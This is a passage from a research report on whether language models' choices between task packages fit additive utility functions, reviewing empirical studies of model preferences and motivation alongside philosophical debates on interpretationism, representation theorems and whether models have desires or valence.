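This function is additive over the two payoffs and the environment only if q is zero. A model that values only equality prefers a partner's payoff of 10 to one of 5 when it has 10 itself, but prefers 5 to 10 when it has nothing, which violates independence. When models had no instructions about what to value, the estimates of q were close to zero in both the questions and the games. An additive function would therefore fit their choices nearly as well as the full one, but Abels and colleagues did not test for other interactions among the payoffs and the environment.

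The other weights changed between the questions and the games. In the questions, all three models gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own. In the games, they gave it almost none, and most of the weights on the environment were much lower. Abels and colleagues used the answers to predict choices in the last round of each game. In every game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. Poor planning can't explain this, because there were no later rounds to plan for.

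Play in one game predicted play in another much better. Abels and colleagues gave each model 23 sets of instructions about what to value, estimated its weights and decision habits from one game, and used those estimates unchanged to predict its choices in another. In most cases, these predictions were at least as accurate as predictions that assumed the model followed its instructions perfectly. The exceptions were for Qwen and Muse, where predictions were slightly less accurate in transfers to or from the game with the exhaustible resource.

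This is the best evidence here that an estimated objective can predict choices in a new setting. However, each set of instructions was the same in both games, so the models may have been following the prompt rather than acting on a preference they have without it. Identical instructions also did not always produce the same weights. When told to care only about the environment, the models had an average environmental weight of 0.985 in the game about avoiding a loss, but 0.423 in the game with the exhaustible resource. Each game also had only one wording, and the model knew the rule its partner followed.

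### Reported motivation

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Zhou and Ackerman's result. The experimenters asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate conversations, the models did the tasks, and a language model judged the results. The ratings correlated with overall performance at 0.33 to 0.41, depending on how and when the experimenters asked for them. The ratings also predicted choices. When a model was offered the same pair of tasks twice and chose the same one both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other.

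But the two studies measure different things. Nahum and colleagues compared performance on different tasks, while Zhou and Ackerman kept the task fixed and changed only the consequences of success. The models rated tasks such as explaining code highly and tasks such as counting to a billion low. A model can explain code well and cannot finish counting to a billion, so ratings and performance would be correlated even if the ratings were only forecasts of how well the task would go and motivation played no part.

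The two studies' results mostly agree where their designs overlap. Nahum and colleagues also added promises and discouraging messages to the same tasks. A promise of $1,000 for success raised the reported motivation and made models more likely to choose the task, but incentives and encouragement did not reliably improve the work. Telling a model that a task was meaningless or that trying hard was pointless made the work worse. The second message is close to an instruction to make less effort, and Zhou and Ackerman also found that models respond to instructions about effort.

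A model's reported motivation is evidence that its answers about tasks agree with its choices between them, but not that it works harder for outcomes it prefers.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies fits an additive function to choices between packages and then uses it to predict what a model does with packages it has never seen. Such an experiment would need more than our nine packages. Take the ranking from the start of the report:

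AX, BX, AY, AZ, CX, BY, BZ, CY, CZ.

Suppose we leave BY out and try to predict its rank from the other eight packages. Independence implies that it ranks below AY and above BZ, but additivity doesn't determine whether it ranks above AZ or CX. Two sets of values fit the other eight packages equally well. Values of 6, 3 and 0 for the writing tasks and 5, 1 and 0 for the coding tasks put BY below both AZ and CX, while values of 9, 7 and 0 and 8, 4 and 0 put it above both.

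Eight writing tasks and eight coding tasks make 64 packages. The experimenter could set aside 16 of them, with each task appearing in two of the 16, and fit the values to choices among the other 48. Leaving out whole packages matters because ordinary fitted utilities can't score packages that weren't used in the fitting. At Hung's rate, asking about all 2,016 pairs in both orders and five wordings would take about three hours.

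For each pair that includes an unseen package, we run the linear program twice, adding one possible answer each time. If both answers are compatible with the earlier choices, we have no prediction to test. The score should count only pairs that involve a trade-off, and we should compare it with the score of a simple rule, such as always choosing the package with the better writing task. If the original choices contain errors, we can use an additive random-utility model instead, but its predictions also depend on how we model the noise.

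The last stage is to predict when the model will do dull work to get an assignment it prefers. We can add a dull job, such as formatting records, as a third component and use forced choices to estimate how much each record lowers the total value. Suppose BY has a value of 4, AZ has a value of 6 and formatting each record subtracts 0.5. During ordinary work, we then give the model BY as its next assignment and let it exchange BY for AZ by actually formatting some records. The exchange gains 2, so the model should make it for three records, which subtract 1.5, but not for five, which subtract 2.5. We should write down these predictions before the model starts.

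The earlier studies suggest keeping the rules simple enough that a mistake in arithmetic can't be taken for a preference, giving the model no instructions about what to value, and describing the same exchange in different ways. For decisions under uncertainty, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats three instructions as equivalent for an expected-utility maximiser: act above a probability of 33 per cent, count a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and take a bet at two to one.

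A separate test could measure effort by keeping the task fixed and promising the model different packages as its next assignment. Some runs should instead ask the model to try harder, to confirm that the judges can detect better work. We should also try to predict each model's exchanges using the values fitted to another model. If those values predict as well as the model's own, the function may describe preferences that many models share, or which tasks are easier, and we would have learned little about the particular model.

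## What a pass or a failure says about a model's goals

When a model passes the test, an additive utility function describes the choices it has made. The claim that the function will also predict the model's future choices needs separate evidence, and so does the claim that something inside the model does the job of a goal.

Suppose two models give the same 36 answers about our nine packages, and the answers fit an additive function. One model has learned a value for each of the six tasks and adds the values up. The other has memorised a ranked list of the nine packages. The linear program returns the same result for both. But if we introduce a seventh task, D, we can estimate its value to the adding model from a few choices, then predict many of that model's other choices involving D. We can't do this for the memorising model, because its list includes no package containing D. Changing the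 adding model's stored value for task A would also affect AX, AY and AZ together, whereas the memorising model stores no task values to change.

### Having desires by fitting a pattern

Some philosophers think that fitting a pattern of rational choice is closer to having desires than this example suggests. According to *interpretationism*, to have a belief or desire is to behave in ways that the best interpretation explains by citing it. Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed the view by imagining a *radical interpreter*, who knows every physical fact about a person and must work out from that what the person believes, wants and means.

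Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reconstruct the argument in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*. Everyday talk about minds contains platitudes, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. For Lewis, these platitudes define the mental words in them, so a desire is whatever state plays the role that the platitudes give to desires. Decision theory, which Lewis called "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons", makes the platitudes precise. A representation theorem that Ethan Bolker proved for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory shows that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, there are probabilities and utilities that reproduce them. If having beliefs and desires simply means that such probabilities and utilities fit, an interpreter who knows the preferences can't be wrong about the person's beliefs and desires.

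The argument depends on that last "if". Meacham and Weisberg objected in 2011 that the theorem shows only that we *can* represent a person as having certain beliefs and desires, not that the person has them. Interpretationists answer that decision theory states what beliefs and desires are, so there is nothing more to having them than being representable that way.

Davidson also had to explain how the interpreter can begin without knowing the person's language. Rabinowicz points out that Ramsey's method was no help, because it offers people gambles of the form "A if C, B if not C", which they must understand before they can choose. Davidson started instead from preferences between sentences that the interpreter doesn't yet understand. The interpreter first uses patterns in these preferences to identify the phrase for "not both", from which all other logical connectives can be defined. In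 our test, we skip this work by assuming that the model reads "an essay on sorting algorithms" as we do.

For an interpretationist, a language model with the right overall pattern of choices would have desires, whatever it is made of. Choices about nine packages are only a small part of such a pattern, so on this view passing our test isn't enough to show that a model has desires. A model that fails may still have them, because the pattern doesn't have to be additive. Jeffrey's theory, for example, allows a left shoe to be worth more to someone who has the matching right shoe.

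### What the theorems leave open

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing representation theorem can do what interpretationists need. Each one leaves open what the agent believes, imposes conditions that no ordinary agent meets, or relies on facts that the interpreter cannot know.

Jeffrey's theory leaves too much open. It ranks propositions by how welcome they would be as news. Suppose a model is about to receive coding task X, Y or Z, and we know how it ranks every piece of news about this, such as "it will be X" and "it will be X or Y". The utility of "X or Y" is the average of the utilities of X and Y, weighted by their probabilities. Here are two interpretations of the same model:

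| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First interpretation: probability** | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| **First interpretation: utility** | 3 | 0 | −1.2 |
| **Second interpretation: probability** | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| **Second interpretation: utility** | 1.5 | 0 | −2 |

Under both interpretations, "X" is the best news, followed by "X or Y". "Y" and "X or Z" tie, "Y or Z" comes below them, and "Z" is the worst. The rankings agree because the preferences depend only on probability multiplied by utility, which is 0.6 for X, 0 for Y and −0.6 for Z in both. Yet the model considers Z more likely than X under the first interpretation, and X more likely than Z under the second. We could avoid the problem by assuming that for anything the model considers, there is something it would like even more. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's preferences are like this, and find it hard to believe that an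 agent must have such preferences to have desires at all.

Leonard Savage's theory yields a single set of probabilities, but it requires preferences over acts that have the same consequence whatever happens. A later version by Gaifman and Liu needs only two such acts. Even then, someone who thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone must have preferences about an act whose consequence is the same whether the meteorite strikes or humanity lasts another 200,000 years, and no such act seems possible.

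Two other theories keep Jeffrey's weaker conditions but use extra information. Joyce adds the agent's judgments about which of two propositions is more probable, which can't be worked out from its preferences. Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, someone might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. An interpreter couldn't discover this preference by offering a choice between chicken with wine and beef with beer.

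Interpretationists have several possible replies. Lewis held that any remaining indeterminacy reflects either real confusion in the person's mind or constraints on interpretation that we haven't found. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think it foolhardy to wait for the missing constraint, because weak conditions allow too many interpretations and strong ones exclude ordinary agents. The philosopher Robert Williams has proposed choosing the interpretation that makes the agent most responsive to reasons, but Hattiangadi has argued separately that this still doesn't settle what the agent believes and desires. Davidson compared choosing among the remaining interpretations to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The comparison doesn't fit our example, because changing the temperature scale never reverses which of two days was hotter.

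A more radical reply is to reject Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's assumption that there is a fact about what an agent believes and wants, which the interpreter must discover. Daniel Dennett, for example, held that we project beliefs and desires onto a physical system when we find it useful to treat the system as rational. On such a view, two interpretations that work equally well are equally correct. The drawback is that "the model wants X" becomes a claim about which descriptions are useful.

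Our packages involve no uncertainty, so probabilities can't be traded against utilities as they are in the table. But many additive functions fit the same ranking, so someone who thinks there is a fact about how much the model values each task can't determine it from the linear program's solution alone. Someone who agrees with Dennett can treat the solution as part of a useful description, though how useful depends on how well it predicts choices outside the table.

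### Changing the description until the choices fit

Whether choices pass also depends on how we divide the options into components. Take the ranking that no additive function fits, from worst to best:

AX, BX, AY, BY, AZ, CX, CY, BZ, CZ.

Suppose the experimenter notices that B and Z are about the same subject and adds a third component, "belongs together", which only BZ has. With values of 0, 2 and 7 for A, B and C, 0, 3 and 6 for X, Y and Z, and 3 for belonging together, the totals are 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11 and 13. These totals put the options in the right order, so the choices that failed the test now pass it.

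The repair, which gives BZ a number of its own, leaves the test unable to detect any departure from additivity in a model that satisfies independence. With the order of the tasks fixed, 42 rankings satisfy independence. Six of them aren't additive, and all six fail because of a contradiction that involves BZ, so all 42 pass once BZ has its own number.

If we go further and treat each package as a single component with nine levels, every ranking passes. Blume and colleagues prove that when options have no internal structure, cancellation requires only that preferences be transitive and that every option be at least as good as itself. We can remove even the transitivity requirement by treating an option as a different one whenever its alternative changes. GPT-OSS 20B's choices about the runaway car formed a cycle, but the cycle disappears if "the athlete instead of the executive" and "the athlete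 instead of the old woman" are different options.

Blume and colleagues prove a theorem about choices between instructions, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy 100 shares of IBM; otherwise buy 100 shares of Google". Nobody specifies the possible states of the world or the outcomes in advance. If the choices satisfy a cancellation condition, we can use them to construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities under which the chooser maximises expected utility.

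When preferences are complete, each combination of answers to the yes-or-no questions in the instructions is a state, so two questions give four states. An option then specifies an action for each state, just as a package specifies a task for each place. Cancellation yields an additive function, which assigns a number to each action in each state and adds the numbers for an option's actions. To turn this sum into an expected utility, we treat the same action in two states as having two different outcomes. Incomplete preferences may require extra states to represent the different ways of completing the ranking.

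This freedom to define outcomes makes it hard to tell beliefs from desires. Suppose a model must decide on a policy for answering users, some of whom are in a hurry, and ranks four policies from best to worst:

1. always give a short answer
2. give a short answer to users in a hurry and a long one to others
3. give a long answer to users in a hurry and a short one to others
4. always give a long answer.

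One explanation is that the model thinks most users are in a hurry and considers short answers better by the same amount for everyone. Another is that it thinks only a quarter of users are in a hurry, but that a short answer is worth 8 points more than a long one to them and 1 point more to everyone else. The advantage of short answers then adds 0.25 × 8 = 2 to the expected utility for hurried users and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for the others, which gives the same ranking. Blume and colleagues conclude that describing the chooser in terms of beliefs and desires makes sense only if something outside their theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

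*Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) extends the approach to instructions of the form "do this, then do that". The meaning of an action is also part of the construction. Setting the minimum wage at $15, for example, leaves open whether businesses close, so a function picks out the result the agent has in mind. Utility belongs to the final state of the whole sequence, so it doesn't have to be the sum of separate utilities for the steps. Bjorndahl and Halpern note that cancellation is reasonable only if an action's description captures everything relevant to the decision. The labels A and X leave out how much the essay would help with the code, which may be what the model cares about.

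Redescribing the options is legitimate, and often an improvement, as long as the choices could still fail the test. The best safeguard is to decide, before seeing the choices, what the components are and which descriptions count as the same. One way to do this, from Blume and colleagues, is to list statements that the chooser accepts as true. If the list includes the statement that 90 of 100 patients live exactly when 10 die, the chooser must be indifferent between the two descriptions, and changing one's mind about surgery when the figures count deaths instead of survivors is a violation. We can likewise treat five wordings of task A as one level, so that a model that values them differently can fail.

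If the experimenter thinks of a new component only after seeing the choices, other evidence is needed to support it. People who haven't seen the results could rate which tasks belong together. In a four-by-four table, they might identify four related packages, and a single bonus would then have to account for the model's choices about all four. The experimenter should also recalculate the test's power, since in the three-by-three example it fell to zero among rankings that satisfy independence. The same people can then rate new tasks, to check whether the bonus predicts the model's choices about those tasks too.

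Even with these limits, we may not know what the model is choosing between. If adding "listed first" as a component makes the choices fit, and the same bonus predicts new choices, the component is real. But it is a position bias, which tells us little about the model's goals.

### Goals that fail and rules that pass

A model can pursue a simple goal consistently and still fail the test. Suppose its goal is to help as many different people as possible. Writing task A helps Ann and Bob, and B helps Carol. Coding task X also helps Ann and Bob, and Y helps Dan. The packages then help the following numbers of people:

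| | X (Ann, Bob) | Y (Dan) |
|---|---|---|
| **A (Ann, Bob)** | 2 | 3 |
| **B (Carol)** | 3 | 2 |

The model prefers Y to X if the writing task is A, and X to Y if it is B, which violates independence. The cause is diminishing returns, because helping Ann and Bob a second time doesn't increase the number of people helped. If we treat people rather than tasks as the components, and assign a value of 1 to each person helped, the choices fit an additive utility function. This function also predicts the model's choices between any tasks whose beneficiaries we know. The original failure showed that we had divided the options into the wrong components.

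Diminishing returns don't cause a failure when they apply only to a package's total, because packages with higher totals still rank higher. A model with a stable goal can also fail when tasks are complementary, as with the model whose choices favored a matching essay and program.

A model can just as easily pass without a stable goal. Suppose it scores every word for how pleasant it sounds and picks the package with the highest total. Like choosing the shorter description, this rule is additive, and the fitted function predicts choices between new packages as long as the wording stays the same. But the model may reject "a report on a blocked drain" and accept "a report on helping a lovely old fountain flow again", although both describe the same job.

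So all four combinations are possible:

| | Stable goal | No stable goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes** | Earn as much as possible when each task has a fixed fee | Pick the description with the most pleasant words |
| **Fails** | Help as many different people as possible when tasks overlap | Choose by a different rule whenever the wording changes |

A pass is evidence of a stable goal only if models with stable goals pass more often than models without them, and they may not. A model without a stable goal could pass by scoring the words in the task descriptions, because such a rule is additive by construction. A model with a stable goal could fail because many sensible goals depend on how tasks combine. Suppose 40 per cent of models with stable goals would pass, and 60 per cent of models without them. If we start with a 50 per cent estimate that a model has a stable goal, a pass should lower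 it to 40 per cent and a failure should raise it to 60. Nobody knows the real pass rates, but an experimenter can change them. Wording the descriptions in several ways, so that word-based rules give different answers for each, makes it harder for models without stable goals to pass. Choosing unrelated tasks makes it easier for models with stable goals to pass.

### An objection to measuring goals at all

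Some critics think no test of this kind can measure goals objectively. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a measure by MacDermott and colleagues. Under this measure, a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues the goal as well as possible. The standard example is a mouse in a maze, which heads for the cheese more often than it would by chance.

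Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese from the mouse's maze. Every path is now equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random behaves exactly like one that is looking for it. Then they add a black hole that the mouse reaches whichever way it turns. Is reaching the black hole the mouse's goal? MacDermott and colleagues proved that their measure is zero when a system can't affect how well a goal is achieved. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether the mouse counts as affecting the outcome depends on how we model the situation. Everitt and colleagues propose first measuring what a system is able to do, and then how fully it uses that ability for the task.

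Our protocol could go wrong in the same way, because we leave out pairs whose choice rates are close to 50 per cent. If a model answers at random, that will exclude most of its pairs. If none remain, any additive function fits and the model passes, but this pass is no more evidence of a goal than the mouse's "search" for the missing cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard's other main objection concerns how finely we specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and its path is consistent with all three. They find the same problem in methods that look inside a system, such as Xu and Rivera's, which trains classifiers on models' internal activity to recognise goal-directedness. They also point out that the usual methods model a single agent, and the calculations become intractable once agents respond to one another. They conclude that measures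 of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system.

This is a fair description of what a pass shows. Someone has to choose the components, and the example of Ann and Bob shows that the verdict can depend on that choice. But once we have fixed the components, we can check whether the choices contain a balanced set by counting, and whether a forecast comes true doesn't depend on who made it. The objection is a reason not to conclude from a good fit that we have found *the* goal, but we can still test whether one description predicts better than another. We could also distinguish between some of the mouse's possible goals by replacing the cheese with other food.

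### Looking for the goal inside the model

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs and desires. Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that models do, because models can answer questions and make suggestions. Goldstein and Levinstein test models against existing philosophical theories in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They reason that nearly all of these theories explain beliefs and desires through some combination of internal representations and stable dispositions to act.

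Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence of representations. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Simple classifiers could then predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on dispositions to act suggestive but inconclusive. They think the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals.

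An internal representation of the board is not itself a goal. The evidence closest to our subject comes from Gilg and colleagues (2026), who fitted utilities to models' choices between tasks and found a direction in the models' internal activity that tracked those utilities. Pushing the activity of Gemma-3-27B along this direction could make it choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. But the same intervention had no effect on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, and removing the direction left ordinary choices almost unchanged. The philosopher Iwan Williams, who discusses this work in *Do bots feel bad?*, concludes that they had found at most part of the mechanism behind the choices.

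Williams uses Sripada's distinction between a scale that *reflects* preferences and one that *generates* them. Choices alone can establish only a scale that reflects preferences, even if the scale is additive. To show that an additive function generates the choices, we would look for an internal state that tracks the value of task A and increase it. If the model adds up values, the combinations AX, AY and AZ should all become more attractive and stay in the same order. If only AX becomes more attractive, the state probably represents that combination.

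Even a state that generates choices doesn't have to be a feeling. Williams writes mainly about *valence*, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a mental state. He sets consciousness aside and asks whether anything in a model plays the causal role that pleasure and pain play in animals. Ren and colleagues had given models transcripts of conversations, presented as if the models had taken part, and asked which one had made them happier or less sad. The answers were coherent, and utilities fitted to them predicted 84.6 per cent of preferences. Classifiers that used only the models' internal activity predicted 82.9 per cent.

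Williams argues that states other than pleasure could produce the same results. A model might want one conversation more than another without finding either pleasant. It might judge one more valuable, hold false beliefs about its own feelings, or play a character who has feelings. A calm chess player can likewise keep track of who is winning without feeling much pleasure or displeasure.

Behaviour outside the questionnaire doesn't settle the matter either. Some of Ren and colleagues' models had a much stronger tendency to end bad conversations than others. Williams suggests that a model may simply have learned which conversations are inappropriate, and that this judgement could produce both the report and the decision to stop. None of the three main studies he reviews tested whether a model will act to change its own state, as a person with a headache takes a painkiller. One of the three,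 by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same internal representations for the assistant's emotions as for those of users and fictional characters, whereas being in pain should differ from thinking that somebody else is.

Ren and colleagues also had models compare bundles of experiences, and Williams accepts that the results suggest the sizes of the differences between utilities are meaningful, not just their order. But a system can have preferences like this without feeling anything. So even if a model's choices between bundles passed the full test, we would not know whether anything is pleasant or unpleasant for it.

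### What repeating the test would add

A single pass covers one set of wordings, one persona and one version of a model. To test for stability, we have to vary these and check whether the same objective still accounts for the model's choices.

Rewording the tasks is the best check on shallow rules. The word-scoring model passes within each wording, but its values for the tasks change from one wording to the next, so it can fail the protocol's joint test of all the wordings. To make that failure likely, some wordings should make A sound pleasant and B dull, and others should do the reverse.

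The joint test across personas can show that the preferences don't come only from an assigned role. But a model may have learned in training that a good assistant prefers certain tasks, whatever role it is playing. We can't tell by repeating the test whether the model wants to do those tasks or has only learned what to answer.

A new version of a model is a new test subject because its weights are different. If one set of values fits several versions, the cause is probably something they share, such as their training data or the developer's idea of how the assistant should behave. If each version passes with its own values, each may still have a stable goal, but we shouldn't use the old values to predict what the new version will do. A change in values between versions therefore isn't evidence that the earlier version lacked a goal.

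The repetitions should also test more than answers to questions about packages. In the incentive experiment, models ranked outcomes consistently but didn't reliably write better when a preferred outcome depended on it. If the same six values also predicted which work a model accepts, exchanges or abandons, a rule for answering questionnaires would no longer explain the results. An interpretationist could then reasonably say that the model wants some tasks more than others. Someone who thinks a goal must be an internal cause would still ask for experiments like the one by Gilg and colleagues.
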